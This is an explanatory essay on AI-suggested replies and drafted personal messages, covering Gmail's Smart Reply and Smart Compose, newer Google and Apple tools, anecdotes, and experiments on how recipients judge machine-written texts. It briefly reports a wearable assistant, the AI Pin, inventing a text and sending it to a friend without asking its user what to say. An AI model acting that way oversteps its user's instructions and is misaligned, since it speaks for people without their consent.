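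A clearer or kinder message can benefit the recipient as much as the sender. If Tom's own draft would restart the argument, Maya may prefer one that doesn't. Another couple, who kept arguing about chores, turned on ChatGPT's voice mode together and asked it to "translate" each side to the other. The woman found this "weirdly helpful". Neither was deceived, and both had agreed to share their words.

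But Maya also uses Tom's messages to learn what he is like. If he is still annoyed with her, a gentle draft may hide a problem they need to discuss. Battisti also worries that if every reconciliation depends on ChatGPT, the couple can't tell whether they could manage one alone. This is a good reason not to use drafts for every argument, but a much weaker reason to avoid one when Tom would otherwise send nothing.

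### From a completed word to a drafted apology

The arguments don't all begin at the same point. The table gives a rough judgement for messages between friends.

| Argument | Completed word | Suggested phrase or reply | Drafted apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort shows care | Hardly applies | Applies a little, since a quick reply promises little effort | Applies strongly |
| Honesty | Doesn't apply, since people expect such help | Applies if the message seems carefully composed | Applies unless the recipient knows |
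| Lost practice | Concerns spelling | Concerns phrasing | Concerns working out what to say |
| Control of suggestions | Applies slightly | Applies | Applies |
| The other person's privacy | Depends on what the program reads | Depends on what the program reads | Applies if the sender shares the conversation |

The company's control over wording is the first concern to arise as a program supplies more of a message. In Arnold's caption experiment, single-word suggestions were enough to make people's descriptions more predictable. Privacy depends on how much of the conversation the program reads and where it sends that text, so a three-word suggested reply can raise the issue while a long draft based on Tom's own notes may not.

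The length of a machine-suggested passage is also a poor guide to how much it means to the recipient. If Tom has always signed off with "cheers" and now accepts the keyboard's suggestion of "love", that word may matter more to Maya than three machine-drafted paragraphs about hospital parking.

Wei, Kang and Liu (2023), in *What if I Use Help for This?*, give some support to the idea that help should be judged by the task. They asked 114 people in the United States about 25 things friends do for each other, such as giving financial advice or painting a picture. The more an activity called for sincere effort or personal judgement, the less appropriate people found outside help. The correlations were modest (0.22 for sincerity and 0.27 for subjectivity) and were the same whether the help came from AI or from people online. This suggests that people object partly to handing over the task at all.

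The case is harder to classify if Tom writes the apology himself and asks a chatbot whether it sounds cold. Battisti would call this proofreading, because Tom has done the thinking and chosen the words. Wang and Luppi also treat spelling corrections and synonyms as harmless, but they count AI as a third party once it interprets the partner. To answer Tom's question, the chatbot has to predict how Maya will react.

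## Suggested replies and drafts in actual use: system records, surveys and reported cases

These arguments matter more in practice if many people let software word their personal messages. Company records partly show whether they do. The most detailed records cover the early years of two Gmail features, Smart Reply and Smart Compose.

### How Smart Reply chose its suggestions

Google launched Smart Reply in November 2015 in Inbox, a separate app for Gmail users. Typing on a phone was slow, and the engineers analysed several million emails and found that about a quarter of the replies had 20 words or fewer. Kannan and colleagues describe how the system chose the three replies it offered as buttons.

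A small neural network first predicted whether the user would reply from a phone, based on the words in the email, whether the sender was in the user's address book and whether the user had answered that person before. Only about 11 percent of messages passed. The engineers wanted to withhold suggestions when no reply was needed, as with most newsletters, and when a short answer would be inappropriate, such as after an open-ended question or on a sensitive topic. If Maya had emailed Tom about a frightening diagnosis, a system working as intended would have shown him no suggested replies.

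If the email passed, a larger network processed it and estimated the likelihood of each reply in the approved set. To build that set, the engineers sorted the few million most common sentences in users' emails by meaning. They began with about 100 kinds of reply, such as thanks, and labelled three to five examples of each by hand. A program then applied the labels to similar sentences and found further categories, and human raters checked the results.

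Scoring every approved reply would have taken too long, so the system built replies one word at a time and dropped any that no longer matched the beginning of an approved one. When it kept 16 partial replies at each step, it found the same best reply as a full search 93 percent of the time.

The highest-scoring replies were often nearly identical. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", all of the top ten were ways of saying yes. Using the rules described earlier, the system left out repeats and, if there was no refusal, searched again among refusals alone to add one. The user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". When the engineers turned these rules off, people tapped suggestions about 7.5 percent less often.

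Kannan and colleagues suggest that refusals scored badly partly because people prefer to word them less directly. Adding a refusal to the suggestions gives Tom a real choice, but if they are right, the suggested refusal may be blunter than anything he would write to a friend.

### The "I love you" problem

An early prototype of Google's tool for suggesting email replies kept proposing "I love you" in response to almost anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). Engineers had trained the model to produce likely replies, so when its predictions were uncertain, it defaulted to phrases that are very common in email, such as "I love you", "Thanks" and "Sounds good".

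They fixed the problem by comparing how likely a reply was after the email with how likely it was in general. The simplest way to do this is to divide the first probability by the second. The example below uses invented numbers for replies to an email from Maya saying she has a fever.

| Reply | Probability after this email | Probability across all emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
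| "Sounds good" | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| "Feel better soon!" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

"Feel better soon!" is the least likely of the three replies after Maya's email, but it now ranks first because the email makes it 20 times as likely as usual.

The correction made replies fit the email better, but it didn't account for the relationship, because the scoring network's only input was the incoming message. If Tom's wife and his dentist had both written "See you at six", the network would have given each possible reply, including "I love you", the same score in both cases.

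### Smart Compose and the 60-millisecond limit

Smart Compose, which Google announced in 2018, had to make a new prediction after almost every keystroke, whereas Smart Reply had to run only once for each email. A response stops feeling instant after about a tenth of a second, so Chen and colleagues required the system to answer within 60 milliseconds at least nine times out of ten.

That limit ruled out some of the better models. *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018) reports that a model designed like a translation system predicted well but was too slow by orders of magnitude. The engineers instead represented each word of the subject line and previous email as a list of numbers and averaged the lists. Averaging is fast but loses word order, so "I can come if you can't" and "you can come if I can't" produce the same result. Even this version took hundreds of milliseconds on ordinary processors. Specialised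 chips cut the average time to tens of milliseconds.

The engineers also gave up some accuracy on long phrases for speed. In tests on stored email, a large model matched the writer's words in 44 percent of five-word suggestions, compared with 32 percent for a small one, but took about four times as long to produce a suggestion. Today's tools that write whole drafts don't face the same limit, because someone who asks for a draft of an apology will wait a few seconds for it.

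### Personal phrases, bias and memorised text

The shared model made the same predictions for everyone, so Chen and colleagues added a small model for each user, trained on the emails that person had sent in the past few months. The system blended the two sets of predictions:

P = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(shared)

In tests, giving the personal model a weight of α = 0.4 worked best. Suppose Tom often calls Maya "Maz", and his personal model gives that word a probability of 0.5 after "Hi". The word wasn't in the shared model's training data, so that model gives it zero. The blend gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which may be enough to put a private nickname at the top of the list. After Google added personal models, people accepted suggestions about 6 percent more often.

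The system trained one personal model per user, not one for each person the user wrote to. A phrase that Tom uses only with his sister could therefore turn up in an email to his landlord. Similarly, the model Weinberg trained on his own conversations mentioned his religious background in unrelated small talk.

The shared model had also picked up stereotypes. When a user wrote about meeting an investor, it suggested "Did you want to meet him", and for a nurse it suggested "her". The engineers removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. This prevented suggestions that assumed a stranger's sex, but it also removed harmless ones, such as "hope she feels better" in an email about someone's mother. It did not address any stereotypes that don't involve pronouns.

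Training on people's emails posed a different risk. The model might memorise something that only one person had written, so that someone typing "the alarm code is" could see a stranger's code. The engineers replaced rare words, personal names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders before training. They then tested the model to check that it had memorised only common phrases that several people used. Chen and colleagues give no figures from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how common a phrase had to be or how often the model failed.

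### What Google offers in late 2026

Google's newer tools run on Gemini, its family of large language models. In January 2026, the company turned Smart Reply into Suggested Replies, which can write a longer answer to fit the conversation. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the example of an aunt who asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a gathering. Gmail drafts an answer in the user's "tone and style" for the user to edit or approve.

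A Google executive told Fortune (2026) that the AI analyses past emails to learn the user's writing style, usual greetings and sign-offs, and "what's going on in your life". Smart Compose's personal models counted short runs of words in sent mail, whereas the newer Suggested Replies can use details such as flight times and hotel booking codes, according to Google's help page. The user can see which emails a suggestion drew on but can't edit the list.

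"Help me write" produces a whole email from an instruction. One of Google's sample instructions is "Write an apology to my child's teacher for their absence". The personalised version also takes details from other emails and stored files without being asked. If Tom asked it to apologise to Maya for forgetting the hospital trip, the draft might mention that her appointment was at 9:15, because she had emailed him the time a week earlier.

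Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) lists uses for the tool such as answering customers, reporting progress and writing grant proposals. The listed use closest to personal messaging is communication between teachers and parents.

In its January announcement, Google promised everyone free Suggested Replies that "match how you write", but its help page says that people with personal accounts need a paid AI plan to get replies in their own style. Google may have changed the rules after the launch, or the announcement may have described the paid version too loosely. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, people with free personal accounts can use these writing tools only in the United States.

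### What Apple offers

Apple's Smart Reply is unrelated to Google's feature of the same name. It works in Messages, the iPhone's texting app, so it is more likely than an email tool to appear in conversations between friends and partners. According to Apple's guide to an earlier version, the user taps a suggestion above the keyboard and the phone drafts a reply in the text field, which the user can edit before sending.

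MacRumors' *14 Ways Apple Is Improving Messages in iOS 27* (2026) reports that with iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software, Smart Reply can reflect the user's writing style. iGeeksBlog's *Apple just upgraded Messages in iOS 27* says the style also adapts to each recipient. If so, this would address a weakness of Smart Compose's personal models, but the claim comes from one reviewer's account of trying the software.

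The new software also offers whole messages. MacRumors' *iOS 27* describes a "Write with Siri" button above the keyboard that can compose a message, proofread one or give feedback on it. The same button therefore offers very different kinds of help. Battisti, for example, accepts proofreading an apology but objects to having one written.

Apple (2026) says that the new Siri can search a user's messages, emails and photos. The Messages app can also suggest actions, such as searching the photo library when a friend asks for pictures from a trip, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Introduces Contextual Call and Messages Features* (2026).

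| Tool | What it writes | How it uses earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail Smart Reply, 2016 | One of three short approved replies | Checks whether the user has answered the sender before |
| Gmail Smart Compose, 2019 | The next few words | Learns common phrases from the user's sent emails |
| Gmail Suggested Replies, 2026 | A reply to the current email | Takes details and style from past emails, on eligible plans |
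| Gmail "Help me write", 2026 | A whole email from an instruction | Takes details and style from emails and files, on eligible plans |
| Apple Smart Reply, iOS 27 | A reply in Messages or Mail | Reflects the user's writing style |

### On by default, and hard to turn off

On November 10, 2026, Google (2026) began extending "Help me write" to everyone aged 18 or over with a school or work account. This version doesn't personalise its drafts. It is on by default, though users and their organisations' administrators can turn it off.

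Being on by default matters less for "Help me write" than for suggested replies, because "Help me write" does nothing until the user types an instruction. A suggested reply appears without a request, and the user may read it before deciding what to say. The opinion experiments described earlier suggest that reading it could matter even if the user never taps it.

Gmail has no separate switch for Gemini (Ellis, 2026, *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*). One way to disable it is to turn off Gmail's "smart features", but this also removes Smart Compose, suggested replies and the sorting of email into tabs, which is much older than Gemini. People who want to write every word to friends themselves therefore have to accept promotions in their main inbox. Some people who keep the features on may only want their email sorted.

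The default setting also varies by region. Google tells administrators that Workspace smart features are off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

iPhone users have complained about a similar bundle. In March 2025, a user wrote in the Apple forum thread *How do you turn off "smart replies" for macOS/iOS Messages?* that they liked the idea of several other Apple Intelligence features but had disabled the whole system to get rid of suggested replies.

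Gmail's settings also caused a wider public dispute in November 2025, when the blogger Dave Jones warned users that Google had automatically opted them in to letting it train AI on their private messages and attachments. The security company Malwarebytes read the settings the same way. TechSpot reports that Google called this inaccurate. According to the settings, Google would use people's information to personalise their experience, which could mean consulting a person's emails to write that person's replies without training a model that serves everyone.

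The suspicion had some basis, though. Google had trained Smart Compose's shared model on users' emails, from a collection of about 8 billion messages in English. Its engineers couldn't read the messages, but many users probably didn't know that their emails had influenced the suggestions other people saw.

### What the usage figures count

By 2016, people were using Smart Reply for 10 percent of the replies they sent from Inbox on phones. The 11 percent figure is the share of all incoming messages for which the system offered suggestions. If someone receives 1,000 emails and answers 100 of them by phone, the system offers suggestions for about 110 emails, and the person uses a suggestion for about 10 replies. In this example, the person uses a suggestion from roughly one set in 11.

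People could use fixed replies so often partly because short emails are predictable. When the writer's actual reply was in the approved set, the model ranked it among its top ten 48 percent of the time. A list of the ten most common replies, chosen regardless of the email's content, would have included it 32 percent of the time.

The 10 percent figure doesn't distinguish "Sounds good" sent to a colleague from "Love you too" sent to a husband. Google's engineers could see only combined statistics, which protected users' privacy but kept the engineers from learning how people used suggestions in close relationships. The records also can't show whether someone tapped a suggestion because it was exactly what they meant or because it was good enough.

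Smart Compose's best-known figure comes from Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that it saved users more than a billion characters of typing each week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users at the time, so the average was less than one character per user per week. That average is misleading because the system covered only a few languages and some people must have used it far more than others.

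A newer figure from Google looks much higher. According to internal data that Fortune reported in January 2026, 70 percent of business users who used "Help me write" in Gmail or Google Docs took its suggestion. This excludes everyone who never asked for a draft. If ten employees in a company of 100 try the tool and seven accept a draft, the figure is 70 percent, although 93 employees have accepted nothing. The figure also combines emails with documents, and someone who accepts a draft may rewrite most of it before sending.

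Surveys can cover what these records miss, such as whether a message went to a manager or a parent, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Ellis's article includes a readers' poll with the question "Do you use Gemini in Gmail?" and four possible answers, from "Yes, all the time" to "No, I want to disable it". Someone who reads Gemini's summaries every day but writes all their own emails could truthfully choose the first answer. The sample would also be unusual, because people reading an article about how to turn Gemini off are more likely than most to dislike it.

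A better question would specify a period, a recipient and an amount of help, such as "In the past month, have you sent a friend or relative a message that AI wrote most of?" Even then, some people might not count a tapped suggestion as AI, and others might not want to admit to using a chatbot.

### Confessions, slips and a private nickname

Some people have admitted anonymously to using AI for personal messages. The artist Olivia Tai set up a box in a San Francisco park with a sign that read "Confession box: Everyone has an AI secret." She has since run the project over a dozen times, including in Denver and New York. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes several of the notes people left. One person had AI write a breakup text. Another used ChatGPT for every text to a boyfriend, and a third used it for a letter to a girlfriend's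 grandmother on her 80th birthday. A fourth was "not proud" of having used it to win an argument.

The notes show that some people use AI for messages in which recipients would probably expect the sender's own words. They can't show how many people do this, because passers-by with nothing to confess had no reason to write a note, and nobody checked whether the notes were true. Tai took the word "confession" to suggest that people felt at least a little guilty, but the word came from her own sign.

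Other cases come to light by accident. In a letter that Pulley answers in the advice column *Ask Anna*, a reader says she admired her boyfriend's thoughtful texts for the first four months of their relationship. Then he sent one that began "Here's a message you can send to your girlfriend." He had copied the chatbot's introduction along with the message. She had thought he was good at expressing himself, so the slip also changed how she saw his earlier texts.

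Vox describes a film producer named Sadler who used ChatGPT to write apology texts to his wife and added mistakes so that she wouldn't suspect it. The texts are hard to defend as ordinary borrowed wording, because he expected his wife to care how he had written them and tried to mislead her. Discovered cases are also a poor guide to how well people detect AI, because careful senders are less likely to be caught and the clumsiest messages are the most likely to end up in an advice column.

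A recipient who knows the sender well may notice a change in style. In *Why Are People Using AI to Text Their Friends?*, Nguyen describes catching up on emails from a friend of about ten years and sensing that something was off. But people who notice nothing don't write about it, so such accounts can't show how reliable the feeling is.

The British writer Polly Hudson had the opposite experience. Tech Times UK's *Wife Tests AI Replies on Her Husband* (2026) describes her Guardian column of November 22, 2026, in which she says she had tried and failed to turn off the suggested replies on her iPhone. Bored on a bus, she started using them to answer her husband. He didn't notice, even when she sent "You're a classic!", which didn't sound like her.

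One of the later suggestions ended with a nickname that only Hudson used for him. She wrote that "a chill descended in my soul" when she realised that the phrases were specific to her. The phone was now suggesting a name that normally shows closeness because only one person would write it.

A program can do this without understanding a marriage. Smart Compose's personal models could have learned a nickname by counting words in sent emails. Hudson's phone may have learned it from her writing style or from earlier messages in the same conversation. She also felt that accepting some suggestions made the phone offer more, but she may have been paying closer attention by then.

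Her husband's failure to notice is weak evidence about recipients in general. He was one person exchanging short, joking texts, and he had no reason to suspect a machine. He might have noticed an odd phrase sooner in a more serious message.

Hudson chose which suggestions to send, but a reviewer of the AI Pin, a wearable assistant, did not get that choice. Willison (2024) quotes a passage in which the reviewer told the device to text a friend named Julian and expected it to ask what the text should say. Instead, it made up a message and sent it: "Hey Julian, just checking in. How's your day going?" The reviewer had never said anything like that to Julian in years of friendship.

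## Conversation experiments with suggested replies

Polly Hudson's husband didn't notice that her phone had written some of her texts, but we can't know how he would have felt about the conversation if she had typed them all. Researchers measure how suggested replies affect the recipient by putting two people in a live text chat and randomly choosing who gets suggestions.

### Two strangers and a list

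For *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues recruited 219 pairs of strangers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pair had to agree on the top three changes the site could make to deal better with unfairly rejected work. The researchers decided separately for each person whether to show suggested replies from Google's system, so both members of a pair, one or neither could have them. They didn't tell participants whether their partner had suggestions or which messages came from the suggestions.

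The chats averaged 21 messages in just under seven minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how well seven statements about cooperation, such as "we often criticize each other", fitted the conversation. They also rated how well 16 adjectives, such as "kindhearted" and "shy", described their partner. The researchers combined the adjective ratings into one score for dominance and another for affiliation, which is roughly how warm and friendly a person seems.

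Suggested replies made up 14.3 percent of sent messages, or about three in a chat of average length. People who had them sent 10.2 percent more messages per minute, which is about one extra message per person in seven minutes. Their partners didn't speed up significantly.

To estimate how suggested replies affected the person receiving them, Hohenstein and colleagues compared people whose partners had suggestions with people whose partners didn't. They couldn't just compare people by how many suggestions their partners tapped, because someone who taps a lot may also be bored or in a hurry. They divided the difference in ratings between the two groups by the difference in how often the partners sent suggested replies, a method economists call instrumental variable analysis. If ratings were 2 points higher when partners had suggestions, and those partners used them for 15 percent of messages,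 the estimated effect of going from no suggested replies to only suggested replies would be 2 / 0.15, or about 13 points.

The estimate for cooperation was 15.66 points. At the observed 14.3 percent, that is about 2.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.1. The estimate is too large for an average of ratings from 1 to 7, so the score is probably their sum, which can range from 7 to 49. On that scale the improvement was small, and its size is uncertain. Affiliation also rose, with somewhat stronger statistical support, while dominance didn't change.

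Hohenstein and colleagues describe partners as rating each other "closer", but calling a stranger kindhearted after seven minutes is different from feeling close to them. The estimate is also valid only if having suggestions affected the partner's ratings solely through the suggested replies people sent. If reading suggestions changed what people typed themselves, the estimated effect of the suggested replies would include some of that effect. The researchers excluded six pairs who mostly tapped suggestions instead of having a real conversation, so the results don't cover very heavy use.

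### Actual use and suspected use

The researchers also explained what suggested replies were and asked participants how often they thought their partner had used them, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). People who suspected more use rated their partners as less cooperative, less affiliative and more dominant. Actual use had the opposite relationship with these ratings.

| What differed | Who or what determined it | Result |
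|---|---|---|
| Having suggestions | Random assignment | Sent more messages per minute; rated the partner as less dominant |
| Partner's actual use | Random assignment of the partner's suggestions | Rated the partner as more cooperative and affiliative; typed more positive messages |
| Partner's suspected use | The participant's own guess | Rated the partner as less cooperative, less affiliative and more dominant |

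The two results can both be true because people were poor at guessing. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained about 5 percent of the variation in people's guesses. Many people suspected partners who had typed nearly everything themselves, and many didn't notice the suggested replies they received.

Random assignment supports the claim that actual use improved ratings, but not the claim that suspicion lowered them, because nobody assigned participants to be suspicious. A participant may have thought less of a partner because they suspected a machine. But the partner's short, unhelpful answers could also have seemed uncooperative first, and only then automatic. Participants guessed whether their partner had used suggestions after the chat, when they had already formed an impression. Hohenstein and colleagues adjusted for how much the partner had actually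 used suggestions, but this doesn't remove the effect of a dull or unfriendly conversation.

Suppose Tom taps the suggested reply "Sounds great!" and Maya takes it for his own enthusiasm. She may like him slightly more. That may change if she learns that he tapped it, but this experiment can't show how much her opinion would fall. To measure that, researchers would have to choose at random what to tell her, as they do in studies of the disclosure penalty.

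### Whether suggestions make a conversation more positive

Hohenstein and colleagues ran a second experiment with 291 pairs to test whether the tone of the suggestions mattered. Both people in a pair saw Google's suggestions, only positive ones ("I like it"), only negative ones ("No you are not"), or none. The program picked the positive and negative replies at random from a list, so they often wouldn't have fitted what the other person had just said. This time, the researchers told everyone who would see suggestions that they came from AI.

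A program scored the tone of each conversation from −1 to 1. Conversations with negative suggestions were less positive than those with positive suggestions (d = 0.35) or Google's (d = 0.32). But Google's suggestions didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. An earlier version of the paper (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2021) reported that they did, with a slightly larger sample of 299 pairs, but the published version is the better guide.

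When the researchers removed the suggested replies and scored only what people had typed, the differences in tone almost disappeared. In the opinion experiments, however, suggestions seemed to affect even people who accepted none. Those suggestions contained arguments, while a reply like "I like it" contains little that people could adopt without tapping it.

The first experiment is less clear on this point. Having suggestions raised the tone of people's messages by 0.026 points, and by 0.019 when the researchers left out the suggested replies. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the two estimates are so close that having suggestions may still have affected what people typed. Receiving suggested replies did make people's own typed messages more positive, perhaps because they answered cheerful messages cheerfully.

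Mieczkowski and colleagues (2021) studied 35 pairs of strangers working together on a puzzle. According to Stanford HAI, one person, the director, explained by text how to arrange ten complex shapes, and the other put them in order. In half the pairs, the director had to use Google's suggested replies. The preliminary analysis found that these directors used more positive language, and Naaman presents this shift as confirmed in a talk about the research, *My AI must have been broken*. However, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) says the study found that the positivity of the suggestions didn't carry over to messages people composed themselves.

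These accounts are compatible if the extra positivity came from the suggested replies the directors sent, which would match Hohenstein and colleagues' second experiment. The results on how much people liked their partners were mixed. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also had to use the suggestions, so the study doesn't show what happens when people choose to.

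### Blaming the AI

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, looked at conversations that went wrong. They asked 113 students to chat with someone they believed was another participant but who was working for the researchers. Some students used Google Allo, a messaging app that suggested replies, and others used WhatsApp, which did not. After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on how to rank nine people for five places in a lifeboat.

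The researchers' assistant followed a script, agreeing with the student in some chats ("Makes sense"). In others, the assistant objected and seemed confused ("I don't get it") until time ran out. Each student then divided 100 percent of the responsibility for the outcome between themselves and their partner. Students who had used Allo could also assign some of it to the AI.

| Responsibility after a failed chat | WhatsApp | Allo |
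|---|---|---|
| Partner | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| Student | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| AI | Not an option | 15.8% |

The AI's average share of the blame is high because a few students blamed it heavily. Without the extreme answers, the average was 7.5 percent. In successful chats, the AI's trimmed average share of the credit was 1.5 percent, and students gave their partners about half the credit with either app.

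The paper's title refers to a term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In this experiment, the AI took some of the blame for a person instead. Little of that blame was warranted, because the assistant never used suggested replies, and the conversation contained only those, if any, that the students chose to send.

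Part of the shift may come from the survey question. If a survey offers a third party to blame, some people will probably give it a share. WhatsApp users had no such option, and might have given a few percent to "the app" if they had.

Students also trusted their partners more when using Allo, in both successful and failed chats. Hohenstein and Jung suggest that the cheerful suggested replies made students more inclined to trust. About 26 percent of the words in the suggestions expressed positive emotion, compared with 9 percent in the conversations. But in the larger 2023 experiment, having suggestions didn't significantly change how cooperative or affiliative people thought their partner was. Everyone in that experiment used the same app, while Allo and WhatsApp differed in more than their suggestions. Trust isn't the same as cooperation or affiliation, so the results don't directly contradict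 each other, but the finding about trust needs to be replicated.

This also probably wouldn't help Tom after he forgot to drive Maya to the hospital, because she might blame the phone for a curt reply but not for his failure to turn up.

### Sentences or whole messages

In all these experiments, the suggestions were a few words long. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) tested longer ones, though in email instead of live chat. The 120 participants acted as staff in a politician's office and answered three letters from the public. A third wrote without help, a third could ask GPT-3 for sentences, and a third could ask it for a full draft. Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

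| Help available | Minutes for three replies | Share of text from the model | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Sentences | 15.8 | 51% | 0.60 |
| Full draft | 8.5 | 76% | 0.69 |

Sentence suggestions saved almost no time, even though they supplied half the text. People had to decide what to say, request a suggestion and choose from five options, some nearly identical. People who were given full drafts sent them unchanged about a quarter of the time.

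Readers preferred the edited drafts to replies that people had written alone. But these readers were judging answers to letters about subjects such as health insurance, where a clear reply is most of what the sender wants. A friend may want to know that Tom thought about her. Writers given full drafts were keen to use such a tool for their own email but less comfortable with their representatives using it to answer them. Fu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people wanted less machine help with a birthday card to their mother than with routine work email.

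### Newer tools and closer relationships

Newer studies use more capable language models, but they mostly test other kinds of help. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a language model offered people more polite and validating ways to phrase their messages during political discussions. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and participants' views on policy didn't shift consistently in any direction.

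Another tool asks the user questions about an email and writes the reply from the answers. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), users disagreed about whether the tool brought them closer to the people they wrote to. One felt "a strong sense of closeness" because the exchange had such a good rhythm. Others felt more distant because the replies used words they wouldn't normally choose. A quick reply could similarly please Maya but leave Tom feeling that he hadn't really talked to her.

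Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, replaced the other person with an AI. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes their first study, in which 322 people all believed they were chatting with a human. They felt about as close to an AI partner as to a human one in small talk, and closer to the AI in conversations about emotional subjects. When people were told that their partner was an AI, they felt less close to it and wrote shorter responses.

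Compared with the 2023 correlation, this is better evidence that a belief about who wrote the words can change a relationship. But believing that you're talking to an AI is very different from believing that a friend tapped a suggested reply. People may write less to an AI because they see no point in getting to know it, and that reason wouldn't apply to Maya.

Some studies involve people who are already close. *Remini* (2025) tested a chatbot that guides loved ones through shared memories. People who used it found their partners more responsive than people in a comparison group found theirs. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) examines a chatbot that helps couples take turns disclosing things about themselves. Both chatbots take part openly and prompt people to talk, whereas a suggested reply lets someone answer without having to think of what to say.

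People also ask AI how to handle a conversation and then write the messages themselves, which *From Content to Strategy* (2026) calls AI-guided communication. Users reported that it improved their empathy and communication skills, but their partners might see it differently. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned friends or couples to receive suggested replies from current models.

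### From strangers to friends

The improvement in ratings that Hohenstein and colleagues found may be smaller between friends. Strangers in a short chat have almost nothing except the messages to judge each other by, so a few cheerful replies can noticeably change their impressions. Someone who has known a friend for years probably won't think him kinder because of three extra exclamation marks, or cold because of one flat reply.

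Suspicion could also work differently between Tom and Maya. She knows how he writes, so she might recognise a suggested reply more often than the strangers did. She also has more reason to care, because a stranger on Mechanical Turk only needs a partner who will help finish the list, and "Sounds good" is enough for that whoever wrote it. It would also be enough when Tom and Maya are choosing a time for dinner, so the experiments are probably a better guide to those messages than to an apology.

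The replies in these experiments were also generic. Suggestions that match the user's style, like those Google and Apple now offer, should be harder to detect. They may also be less consistently positive, which could reduce how much they raise strangers' ratings of each other.

A longer experiment could test these possibilities by randomly switching suggested replies on or off on friends' own phones for several weeks and asking both people about the friendship. *Dyadic* (Markowitz, 2026) describes an existing research platform that could do part of this. It can suggest replies to one person in a live chat and send survey questions to either person during the conversation. Researchers could invite pairs of friends to use it, but they would still have to follow each pair long enough to see whether Maya starts to recognise Tom's suggested replies, and whether she minds.

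## Scenario experiments: how recipients judge and how senders feel

Researchers who study machine-drafted messages usually ask people to imagine sending or receiving one, because following pairs of friends for weeks is slow. In a scenario experiment, participants read about nearly the same situation, such as a friend apologising by text, but the researchers vary a detail at random. They might tell half the participants that the friend wrote the apology and the other half that AI did. If the wording is identical, any difference between the two groups' judgments must come from chance or from their beliefs about who wrote it. The live chats couldn't isolate the effect of these beliefs because participants formed their own suspicions.

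Researchers call the drop in a sender's rating when the recipient learns that AI wrote the message a disclosure penalty.

### Love letters and computer code

In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) report six studies of how people see someone who hands a task to AI. The studies included 3,935 British people, and the researchers preregistered all six, fixing their plans before collecting the data. The tasks ranged from practical ones, such as writing computer code or planning a day, to personal ones, such as writing a love letter, an apology or wedding vows.

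Participants often judged people who used AI more harshly than people who did the work themselves, and the difference was largest for the personal tasks. They saw someone who used AI for a personal message as lazier and as less caring, authentic and trustworthy. They also thought less of the message.

Saved effort alone can't explain this. Programmers who have ChatGPT write code save effort too, but participants didn't consistently think worse of their character. Claessens and colleagues conclude that effort matters because of what people infer from it. If a chatbot writes Tom's apology to Maya, the words seem less his own and he seems to care less about apologising. Having it write his daily schedule is different because a schedule isn't supposed to show that he cares about anyone.

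Participants judged people more harshly for using AI in personal messages even when those people had finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. These factors may still have reduced the penalty. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher on apologies in a multilingual workplace. People found an apology less sincere if AI had helped to write it, and were less likely to forgive the sender. These effects were weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar, which fits Battisti's more lenient view of proofreading.

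Admitting to AI use answers the honesty argument but not the signalling one, which may be why it doesn't remove the penalty.

The survey of friendship activities by Wei and colleagues suggests a milder reaction. Participants rated how inappropriate a friend's use of AI would be and how much it would bother them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.02, almost exactly the midpoint, compared with 3.78 for help from people online. These averages cover 25 activities, some of which hardly need a personal touch. For advice on setting financial goals, AI help scored only 3.00, slightly below the 3.39 for human help, though no more than 16 people rated each activity. Being bothered by a friend's use of help is also different from being less satisfied with the friendship.

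### Weaker evidence of warmth

An AI-written apology could lower Maya's opinion of Tom if she takes it as a sign that he is cold and calculating. It could also do so if she thinks it shows very little about him, because he then misses the good impression his own apology would have made.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) used unkind messages to distinguish between these explanations. If using AI looks cold, it should make an accusation seem even colder. If it only makes a message less informative, an accusation should harm the sender's image less when AI helped write it.

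In their first study, 119 people imagined that they and a friend called John had worked on a neighbourhood event that drew harsh criticism. John then sent a text that either apologised or blamed the participant. Some participants also saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. Everyone rated how likely a warm person would be to write like this (W) and how likely a cold person would be (C), each from 1 to 9. The researchers turned the two ratings into a score:

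W / (W + C)

Ratings of 6 for the warm person and 2 for the cold person give a score of 6/8, or 0.75, so the message is evidence of warmth. Equal ratings give 0.5, so the message is not evidence either way.

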